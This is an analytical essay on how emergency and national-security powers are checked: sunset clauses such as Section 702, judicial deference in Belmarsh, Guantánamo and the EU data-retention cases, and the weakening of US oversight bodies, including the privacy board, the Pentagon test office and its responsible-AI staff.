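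Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a separate legal regime for emergencies could make suspending rights seem normal. David Cole opposed the powers themselves, since Ackerman would let the government detain people for up to 45 days without the usual evidence. Ackerman proposed compensating those who proved innocent, but Cole thought it wrong to lock up innocent people to reassure the public. The thresholds would also let just over a fifth of legislators end the emergency powers during a real and continuing war, or demand favours for keeping them.

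Governments could also avoid the thresholds. France moved its emergency powers into ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority. In the United States, Congress could repeal an ordinary statute that set the thresholds, just as the House waived its two-thirds rule by a simple majority in October 2001. The scheme would be secure only if it were written into a constitution.

### When sunset clauses work

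A sunset clause does little if the people who hold the power can renew it themselves. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. By contrast, extending Section 702 and the French emergency required the consent of legislators.

Deadline pressure can also hinder reform. In May 2020, two months after the PATRIOT Act powers had lapsed, the Senate voted 77 to 19 to strengthen the role of outside advocates in the surveillance court. In April 2024, with Section 702 about to expire, senators voted 53 to 40 to reject an amendment based on the same proposal. EPIC attributes the defeat of this and other reforms partly to fear of the deadline and partly to pressure from the White House. Any change would have sent the bill back to the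 House and caused a lapse. Some senators had changed their minds or left by 2024, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

A transition rule like the one for Section 702 can reduce this pressure, because legislators can refuse a bad bill without ending surveillance immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (August 2026) argued that the lack of a deadline gave Congress time for reform. But it also allowed Congress to do nothing, and a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency to act. A transition of a few months would leave time to negotiate without letting a supposedly expired power run for most of a year.

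Secrecy weakens the review that a sunset clause is meant to force, as it did when Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006. According to Banner and Backbone, the government gave Congress four successive compliance reports on Section 702 without declassifying any of them. Members can read classified reports, but voters and outside experts cannot use them to challenge officials' claims.

Above all, a sunset clause depends on opponents who are willing to let the power end. In the American cases, such opposition usually emerged after something had damaged trust in the people using the power. The revelation of warrantless wiretapping held up the PATRIOT Act renewal in 2005, and Snowden's leaks preceded the reform of 2015. In 2020, many Republicans were angry about errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. In 2026, Pulte's appointment drove away Democrats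 who had supported Section 702.

Legislators choose expiry dates years in advance, so they cannot time a vote to follow a revelation like Edward Snowden's. Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in December 2012, less than six months before his first disclosures, and the law was not due to expire again until the end of 2017.

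## When courts defer to governments and when they stop them

A prisoner can sue during an emergency, and a ruling in his favour can end a power before it expires, even one that legislators would have renewed. Goderis and Versteeg's figures suggest that independent courts with the power to strike down laws protected rights in allied countries after 2001. But judges often defer to governments that cite national security, and some legal scholars think they should.

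### The argument for deference

In *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (2013), the law professor Eric Posner defines the deference thesis as the view that courts, legislatures and other institutions should defer to the executive's policy decisions in national security emergencies. He and Adrian Vermeule made the full argument for this view in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*.

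Posner and Vermeule picture a curve of the best combinations of security and liberty that a society can reach. A government already on the curve can get more security only by giving up some liberty. When a threat grows, extra security is worth more, so the best point on the curve shifts towards less liberty. They would leave the executive to find that point, because officials see the intelligence, can act within hours and can drop a measure that works badly. Judges see what the parties show them, often months later, and their rulings bind later courts. They conclude that judges should uphold emergency measures that have any rational basis, which in practice means upholding almost all of them.

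The argument does not need officials to be wise. It needs only that judges who overruled them would, on average, do worse.

Critics usually reply that governments panic, that majorities shift the burden onto minorities, and that each emergency leaves governments with more power. Posner and Vermeule have cogent arguments against all three claims, according to *Foolish Deference*, a sceptical review from the Brennan Center. On panic, they argue that fear can also alert officials to a neglected danger, and that judges are no calmer than anyone else. That is fair, but the USA PATRIOT Act, which granted long-sought powers, suggests that panic may be the wrong worry, because a calm executive can still take advantage of other people's fear.

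Stephen Holmes, another legal scholar, disputes the idea that officials need freedom from rules in an emergency. Emergency room staff follow protocols because they are rushed and the stakes are high, and Holmes thinks officials in a crisis will also make worse choices without rules. But protocols work best in emergencies that resemble earlier ones, and Posner and Vermeule can answer that a new kind of attack is unlike those that came before.

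### Who pays, and who knows

David Cole, a law professor who has represented people caught up in counterterrorism cases, rejects the curve because a government can restrict liberty without improving security. After the September 11 attacks, American authorities detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the investigation. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2003 that the FBI in New York had made little attempt to distinguish those it suspected of terrorism from those it had come across by chance. If a government is restricting liberty without improving security, a judge who stops it does not make the public less safe.

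In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2010) asks who loses liberty and who gains security as a result. Passengers who queue at an airport checkpoint all lose a little freedom and all gain some safety, as drivers do when the law makes them wear seat belts. But when an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because their prayers alarmed another passenger, the men lose liberty and any gain in security goes to the other passengers. Rights exist to limit what a majority may demand of a few people, so Waldron thinks it is a mistake to weigh them against everything else.

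Some people lose safety as well as liberty. In July 2005, London police officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician they had mistaken for a terrorist. In 2002, American officials sent Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer with no involvement in terrorism, to Syria, where his jailers beat him with an electrical cable.

Tamar Meisels agrees with part of this in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, but argues that safety is a precondition of liberty and the reason people accept a state. On that view, the two don't have to be balanced against each other. Her argument explains why a state may ask a lot of its citizens, but it gives Arar no reason to accept what happened to him, since he was owed safety too.

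The claim that officials know more is a reason to defer to them, but it also means that others will struggle to check what they say. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, imagines a country called Peacestan, whose government wants a curfew because it expects an invasion. When citizens ask how likely the invasion is and whether a curfew would help, the government says it cannot answer without exposing its sources. Anyone may have an opinion about the curfew, but only the executive decides who gets the facts needed for an informed one. If citizens suspect that officials are exaggerating, they have to ask the same officials for the proof. Sagar concludes that people often discover the right balance between security and liberty only in retrospect.

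Evidence that undermines a government's security claims can take decades to emerge. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which the army had excluded Japanese Americans. In the early 1980s researchers found records showing that government lawyers had known that other agencies disputed the army's claims that Japanese Americans were signalling to enemy ships. A federal court vacated the conviction in 1984, long after the internment had ended.

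*Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes a middle course in which judges stop deferring to officials when there is reason to believe they have lied about an emergency or grossly exaggerated it. This would give officials an incentive to be honest, but someone outside the executive would still have to see enough of the evidence to become suspicious.

### What the Supreme Court did in wartime

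Arguments about deference tend to rely on a few famous cases, such as *Korematsu* or *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a military court could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) covers all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Court decided after oral argument in its 1941 to 2001 terms. It classes 23 per cent of them as wartime cases because the justices heard them during the Second World War or the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf and Afghanistan.

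Epstein and his co-authors matched each wartime case with a peacetime case that was similar in the Court's ideology, the lower court's ruling, the date and the amount of press attention. They did this because most of the wars came early in the period, when the Court was more liberal, so a plain comparison of wartime with peacetime would mislead. With the cases matched, any remaining difference in how often the person claiming a right won should come from the war.

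In wartime, a claimant's chance of winning a Supreme Court case unrelated to the war, such as an ordinary criminal appeal, fell by about 10 percentage points. Other ways of matching cases gave drops of 7 to 16 points. A 10-point drop is large for a court that has sided with claimants about half the time since 1953. *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a summary by the same team (Epstein, Ho and colleagues), adds that the effect was consistent during the Second World War but small during Vietnam, and that it extended to race and sex discrimination cases as well as free speech cases.

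Cases that arose from a war, such as draft and deportation cases, showed no detectable effect. The justices heard fewer than half of these 134 cases during the war. Epstein and colleagues suggest that in such cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress had authorised what the president did. In support, they found that the Court's ideology, which normally predicts its rulings well, did not clearly predict its rulings in these cases. They developed the idea from the same data, so the data cannot properly test it.

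The null result for war-related cases is weaker than it sounds. The main matched estimate was a fall of 1 point with a standard error of 12, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. That range includes a 10-point drop like the one in ordinary cases. The estimate also compares war-related cases heard during a war with those heard after it, so a court that deferred to the government equally in both periods would show no effect.

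Other evidence points to some deference. In cases from 1933 to 2007 that involved the federal government, a cabinet secretary or the president, justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars than in peacetime. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal appeals after 11 September 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms.

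### Belmarsh

Britain's response to the September 11 attacks targeted foreigners. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Britain could not deport a man to a country where he faced a real risk of torture, however dangerous he was. Immigration law let the government detain people only while it was trying to deport them. That left a group of foreign suspects whom ministers said they could neither deport nor put on trial.

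Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of December 2001 let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. Because the European Convention on Human Rights protects liberty, the government also declared a derogation, a formal suspension of some treaty rights. The convention allows this only in a war or a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. No other party to the convention derogated after the September 11 attacks.

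Officials held most of the men in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. The detainees could appeal to a special tribunal that heard secret evidence. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see that evidence and argue against it, but could not discuss it with the detainees. The tribunal could and did rule against the government. In March 2004 it freed one Libyan after finding no reasonable grounds to suspect him, but the others stayed in custody.

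On 16 December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled 8 to 1 that the detention power violated the convention. All the judges except Lord Hoffmann accepted, some with misgivings, that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, regarded that as a largely political question. Lord Hoffmann wrote that the real threat to the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

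The government lost because detaining only foreigners without trial did not fit its own account of the threat. It said that British citizens had also trained in Afghan camps and that some were dangerous, yet ministers had not thought it necessary to detain them without trial. A foreign detainee could leave detention if another country would take him, which made little sense if he was as dangerous as the government said. The Law Lords concluded that the detention power was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality. They did so without reading the secret evidence, which the attorney general had chosen not to put before them.

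Lord Walker, the dissenter, thought the threat serious enough to justify the power. He stressed its safeguards and pointed out that the home secretary had used it against only 17 people in three years.

The ruling did not free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare it incompatible with the convention, and the men remained in detention for nearly three more months. The detention power would have lapsed in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament instead passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, after a sitting of more than 30 hours. The Act created control orders, which applied to citizens and foreigners alike and could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors and telephone use.

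The government had ended the discrimination by applying a milder restriction to citizens and foreigners alike. The bombings in London that July killed 52 people, and three of the four bombers were British-born, so the Law Lords had been right that the danger did not depend on nationality. But the government's defeat in court had also led to a new restriction on the liberty of British citizens.

Judges then limited control orders case by case. In 2007 the Law Lords found that an 18-hour curfew amounted to unlawful detention. In 2009, after a ruling by the European court in Strasbourg, they held that a suspect must learn enough of the case against him to answer it, and the government dropped some orders rather than disclose more. Ministers had placed 52 people under control orders by the time Parliament replaced them in 2011 with a lighter version limited to two years. In 2021 Parliament raised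 the limit to five years.

### Guantánamo

The United States brought its first prisoners to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002. Two weeks earlier, John Yoo and Patrick Philbin of the Justice Department had advised that American courts probably could not hear prisoners' claims there, because Cuba kept formal sovereignty over the land. The main remedy at stake was habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to make the government justify his detention to a judge.

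The Supreme Court first ruled on these detentions on 28 June 2004. In *Rasul v. Bush* the justices decided by 6 to 3 that the federal habeas statute covered Guantánamo. They also ruled that day on the case of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001 and held in a navy prison for most of the time since. The government argued that a court should accept a short official statement about him without further inquiry. Eight of the nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President". In her view, Congress had authorised such detentions when it authorised force in September 2001, but a citizen must be able to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker.

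Hamdi never got his hearing. In October 2004 the government sent him to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his American citizenship. José Padilla, a citizen arrested in Chicago, lost at the Supreme Court in June 2004 because his lawyer had filed in the wrong district. In November 2005, when his case was on its way back to the Supreme Court, the government charged him in an ordinary court, and the justices never decided whether his three and a half years of military detention had been lawful.

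For the other prisoners, the president, Congress and the Court took turns.

| Date | Court ruling | Government's next step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | *Rasul*: the habeas statute covers Guantánamo | The Pentagon set up its own review panels, where prisoners had no lawyers and could not see secret evidence; in December 2005 Congress removed habeas from the statute |
| June 2006 | *Hamdan*: the president's military trials break the rules Congress has set and the Geneva Conventions | In October 2006 Congress authorised military trials and extended the habeas ban to pending cases |
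| June 2008 | *Boumediene*: the Constitution itself guarantees habeas at Guantánamo | The government defended each detention before federal judges |

The first two rulings fit the pattern that Epstein and colleagues describe, because they depended on what Congress had permitted, and Congress could respond with a new statute. *Boumediene v. Bush* rested instead on the Constitution, which lets Congress suspend habeas only in a rebellion or invasion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, held that the government could not avoid this limit by choosing a prison on land it controlled completely but did not formally own. By then, some of the prisoners had been held for six years without a judge reviewing their detention.

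Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in dissent that the decision "will almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". Evidence for that is hard to find. American intelligence officials later concluded that about a fifth of the men released before 2009 had returned to militant activity, but the Bush administration had itself chosen to release nearly all of them.

Prisoners won most of the habeas cases that judges decided in the first two years after *Boumediene*. Then the federal appeals court in Washington made the government's evidence much harder to challenge. In July 2010 a judge ordered the release of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni. The appeals court overturned the order in 2011, holding that judges should presume that government intelligence reports accurately record what their sources said. The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's case, and he died at Guantánamo in September 2012. Most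 of the roughly 780 men held there left because officials decided to transfer them. Fifteen remained in January 2025.

### Data retention in Europe

The European Union's main surveillance law of those years covered nearly everyone. After bombs on Madrid trains killed 191 people in March 2004, European leaders called for rules requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The proposal stalled until the London bombings. The European Commission then produced a draft in September 2005, and the European Parliament approved it within three months by 378 votes to 197. The Data Retention Directive of March 2006 required companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It did not cover the contents of messages.

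Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued in the Irish courts that year. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice only in 2012, and in April 2014 the judges declared the directive invalid. They accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But the directive covered almost the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records. Constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic had already struck down national laws implementing the directive.

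Britain replaced its data retention rules with a statute that Parliament passed in four days in July 2014. Two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged it, and in December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law forbade member states to require "general and indiscriminate" data retention to fight crime.

Investigators reasonably objected that nobody knows in advance whose phone records will matter. Irish police used stored records in the case against Graham Dwyer, whom a jury convicted of murder in 2015. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled in his case that Ireland should not have required companies to store everyone's records to fight crime, but Irish courts upheld his conviction.

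Governments also argued that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states alone. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a French and Belgian case decided in October 2020, the Court of Justice rejected this argument for laws that make private companies store or hand over data, because EU law governs how those companies handle the data. Those rules do not cover a state that intercepts messages itself without imposing duties on companies.

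The judges then gave governments much of what they wanted. They defined national security as the protection of a state's essential functions against activities capable of "seriously destabilising the fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures of a ...", such as terrorism. A government facing a serious present or foreseeable threat of that kind may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited, renewable period, if a court or independent body can review the order. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep records only for particular people or places, plus a few less revealing kinds of data for everyone, such as the internet address from which someone connects.

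In April 2021, France's highest administrative court found that the terrorist threat justified making companies keep everyone's records, as long as the government reassessed the threat every year. That October the government ordered companies to keep the records for a year, and it has issued new orders since. A government can therefore keep using an emergency exception for as long as it can foresee a terrorist attack.

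The limits had more effect in Germany, which had justified its 2015 retention law as a tool against crime. In September 2022, in *SpaceNet*, the Court of Justice rejected the law even though it required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other records for ten. The regulator had not enforced it since 2017, when a German court sided with the internet provider that brought the case. But the Court of Justice has also widened the exceptions. In April 2024 it allowed France to make companies store internet addresses to pursue online copyright infringement, which is far less serious than the Madrid bombings. The companies must keep the addresses separate from data that would reveal people's private lives.

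### What judges can and cannot correct

The informational argument for deference is weakest where a government contradicts itself in public. Without second-guessing any intelligence, the Law Lords could see that ministers were treating equally dangerous citizens and foreigners differently. The justices in *Hamdan* could compare the president's trials with the text of a statute. Sagar recounts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal that judges leave the overall balance alone but insist on the legislature's approval for restrictions on liberty and distrust restrictions that target particular groups. British and American judges did something close to this between 2004 and 2006.

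A government can comply with a ruling and still keep most of what it wanted. Congress authorised the trials, and Parliament extended restrictions to citizens. Making the government comply still has some value, because voters who support a law that can reach anyone are also risking their own liberty, which makes Waldron's trade-off a little more like the airport queue. In practice, though, British ministers used control orders against men they suspected of Islamist terrorism, so most voters had little to fear.

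Delay did more damage.

| Measure | Began | Ruling against it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdi's detention without a hearing | Late 2001 | June 2004 | About 2½ years |
| British detention of foreign suspects | December 2001 | December 2004 | 3 years |
| Guantánamo without constitutional habeas | January 2002 | June 2008 | Nearly 6½ years |
| EU data retention | March 2006 | April 2014 | 8 years |

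A late ruling cannot undo the time a prisoner has already spent in detention, such as three years in Belmarsh. But judges who rule late can see how a threat has developed, and may find it easier to resist the government. Shorter deadlines for the first hearing would help prisoners most, but they might also produce more rulings that defer to the government, as Korematsu did.

These cases at least reached judgment, because the prisoners knew they were being held and the directive was public. Secret surveillance is harder to challenge because American plaintiffs need standing, which means showing that the government's conduct has harmed them or is about to. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was collecting their messages. Four months later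 Edward Snowden's leak provided that kind of proof for telephone records, which allowed *ACLU v. Clapper* to go ahead.

Even people who can prove they were harmed may not get a trial. Maher Arar sued American officials, but the courts dismissed his case before trial, partly because hearing it would have meant examining secret dealings with foreign governments. Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him. Canada held a public inquiry, which cleared him, and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars in 2007.

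In a 1987 lecture that Sagar summarises, US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan argued that American judges defer partly because crises are too rare for them to learn how to test security claims. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a specialist court, had plenty of practice, but it heard only from the government and kept approving bulk collection. The British tribunal that freed the Libyan detainee also sat in secret, but it allowed a special advocate to challenge the evidence.

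## How oversight bodies lose members, staff and access

A watchdog with security clearances can investigate secret surveillance without a plaintiff, which a court cannot do, but it usually depends on the government it watches for members, money, staff and documents. A president who wants to stop an inquiry can withhold any of these without asking Congress to change the law.

In 2006, the Justice Department's ethics office began to investigate department lawyers who had approved Stellar Wind. George W. Bush refused its investigators the security clearances they needed, and the office closed the inquiry. It reopened the inquiry in late 2007, after a new attorney general took office. From 2010, the FBI withheld some grand jury and wiretap records from the department's inspector general, although a statute gave him access to all the department's records. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded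 in 2015 that he was not entitled to all of them, and Congress overrode that opinion a year later.

### The privacy board before 2025

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties as the government's powers grew. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in December 2004, but its members worked under the president's general supervision and he could dismiss them at will, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025). In May 2007 Lanny Davis, the only Democrat on the board, resigned after White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first report.

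Congress rebuilt the board that August as an independent agency with five members, no more than three from one party. It gave members fixed, staggered terms and deleted the words that had them serve at the president's "pleasure", a change emphasised in MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). But Congress did not explicitly require a president to have a reason for dismissing members.

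The new Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members for more than four years. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate did not confirm any successors until August 2012. It confirmed a chairman in May 2013, a month before Edward Snowden's first disclosures. Two presidents and the Senate could each blame the others for the vacancies, so nobody had to defend leaving the board empty.

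The board became influential soon after it had members. In January 2014 it concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of telephone records, 16 months before a federal appeals court agreed. It also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The members of Congress who signed the 2025 brief call the board's report instrumental in the decision to end the programme, but they were defending the board in court, and the report was only one of several pressures on Congress. Still, the board can read classified records that most of Congress cannot, so few legislators could have tested the NSA's claims themselves.

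The board's first report on Section 702, in July 2014, found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. In 2023 a majority of three members was more critical of the searches for Americans' messages and wanted agencies to get the surveillance court's approval for them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the board reported that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. Beth Williams, one of the two Republicans, dissented.

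### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official asked the Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten by email to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and Trump dismissed them. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was the third Democrat, had already planned to leave. One seat was vacant, so only Williams remained.

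The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) needs three members for a quorum. The Record reported that without one, the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that members had already approved. The board also lacked a quorum for more than a year during Trump's first term because of empty seats. PCLOB's *Congressional Budget Justifications* show that its request for 2019 fell by $3 million, to $5 million, partly so that it could spend money left over from that period, so the loss of a quorum can make a smaller budget look sufficient.

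In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board had adopted rules that let staff publish reports without one. Staff used them in April 2026 to release a report on Section 702, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. The report praised the programme and warned that FBI agents might now be searching for Americans too rarely. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, said the report made a strong case for renewal. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it a "BethCLOB report", combining the first name of Beth Williams, the board's only member, with its acronym, PCLOB, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Williams also published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law.

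The report may be right, since professional staff wrote it with access to classified records. But with only one member, the oversight body has nobody to write a dissent, so readers can't compare its conclusions with an opposing view based on the same classified evidence, as they could in 2014 and 2023.

Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) have criticised how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, finding that the process lacks rigour and does little to direct resources, according to the board's *Events and Press*. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore overstates the case when it says the board can no longer issue critical reports. The staff's criticism is useful, though it is more about how well the FBI's process works than whether it violates anyone's rights.

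The removals also worried Europeans, LeBlanc told Just Security. The European Commission's 2023 decision to let companies send personal data to the United States relied partly on the board to check American safeguards. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the decision, but it judged the safeguards as they stood in 2023.

### When a president can dismiss a watchdog

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that Trump had dismissed LeBlanc and Felten unlawfully and ordered their reinstatement. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) gives two main reasons why the president could remove them. The statute does not expressly limit his power to remove members, and courts infer such a limit only for officials who decide cases as judges do, whereas the board analyses and advises.

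The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court, which decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The justices held, six to three, that Congress cannot require the president to have a reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on to create dozens of independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter*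 asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have this exemption.

*Slaughter* does not settle the privacy board's case. The majority wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The privacy board regulates nobody, so Congress may still be free to protect its members from removal. But the majority also treated all power within the executive branch as the president's, and said that if anything more was left of *Humphrey's*, it too was overruled.

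Even if Congress may protect the board's members from being fired, judges must still decide whether it did so in 2007. The board's lack of power weakens the members' case on this statutory question, although it helps them on the constitutional one. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told the appeals court that Congress showed its intent when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause.

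The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control of commissions, because the Senate could stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm his nominees. That may restrain a regulator that the president wants to use, but if he wants a watchdog to do nothing, a quorum rule gives him an easy way to disable it. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed one member in January 2025, and it could not issue final decisions until two of his nominees took office a year later, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). Letting any single member open an inquiry and publish the results would make dismissals less effective.

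### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after several weapons failed badly, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests.

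In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The director's legal duties stayed the same after the cuts. Staffing later partly recovered.

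*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the cuts affected the testing office. The testing office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in 2025, and its remaining staff took on more of them, including some in fields they did not know. The end of the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. Staff also feared that the armed services would use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests.

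GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case. The harm may not have happened yet, or a smaller office may be less likely to notice it. POGO reports that the office dropped 99 programmes from its list. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO explained that some of these had finished testing, merged or ended.

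The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress can reject the cut, but the defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would also make the office responsible for checking that autonomous and AI weapons work against enemies who adapt.

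### The staff who check military AI

The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department follow six tenets that it adopted in 2021. The tenets, which come from a memo, call for oversight, testing and monitoring of AI systems but are not binding.

In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Because GAO selected only ten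 projects, the review cannot show how common these gaps are across the department.

The evidence on staffing is firmer. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete by April. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that time four parts of the department had problems the council might have helped to solve. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

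### Security, speed and other motives

Hegseth justified the test office cuts by claiming that redundant work there was affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also expected to save $300 million a year. The argument for speed has some merit, since delaying a useful weapon can also lead to deaths, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. But Hegseth cut the staff before the office had analysed whether its workforce matched its workload. It was still doing that analysis in June 2026, more than a year later, and only because Congress had asked for it.

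The reasons for the AI division's decline are more mixed. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. In January 2026, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". This looks more like neglect at first, followed by leaders with little interest in correcting it.

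National security pressure explains the privacy board removals least well. The White House gave no reason for them, according to EPIC. Within days Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general and a member of the labour board. In 2026 he removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, according to *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026). Most of these bodies have little to do with security, so a general claim to control the executive branch is a better explanation than fear of an attack. The privacy board removals still weakened oversight of surveillance, but they are poor evidence that security shocks cause such losses.

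The law on disabling an agency through staff cuts is unsettled. In a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the government argued that the bureau's leaders may make even sweeping cuts unless Congress has set staffing levels or reserved money for particular work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*. On that view, Congress would have to write minimum staffing into a watchdog's founding statute. GAO similarly asked whether the test office's director has enough authority over staffing to do what Congress expects.

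### Britain's reviewer and judicial commissioners

Britain has had regular independent reviews of its terrorism laws since the 1980s. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister working part-time, can read secret material and writes an annual report, which the home secretary must put before Parliament. The reviewer has little formal protection, because the home secretary makes the appointment and no statute protects the reviewer from dismissal.

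Reviewers have nonetheless influenced the law. In *A Question of Trust* (2015), David Anderson recommended that judges, rather than ministers alone, approve interception warrants, and Parliament adopted a version of this in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Reviewers have also supported governments, as Lord Carlile did in 2005 when he backed Tony Blair's failed proposal for 90-day detention.

The 2016 Act created judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges. A minister who wants to intercept someone's communications must get a commissioner's approval before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency the minister can act first, but the warrant lapses unless a commissioner approves it within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies, which must by law give it the information and help it needs.

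Oversight bodies' access to information depends partly on the honesty of the agencies they oversee. In 2019 the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had handled intercepted data unlawfully. MI5 had known about serious problems for years before it told him.

| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who controls staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
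| US privacy board | President, with Senate consent | President, unless the courts rule otherwise | Congress sets the budget |
| Pentagon test office | President, with Senate consent | President, who must tell Congress why | Mainly the defense secretary, within a budget set by Congress |
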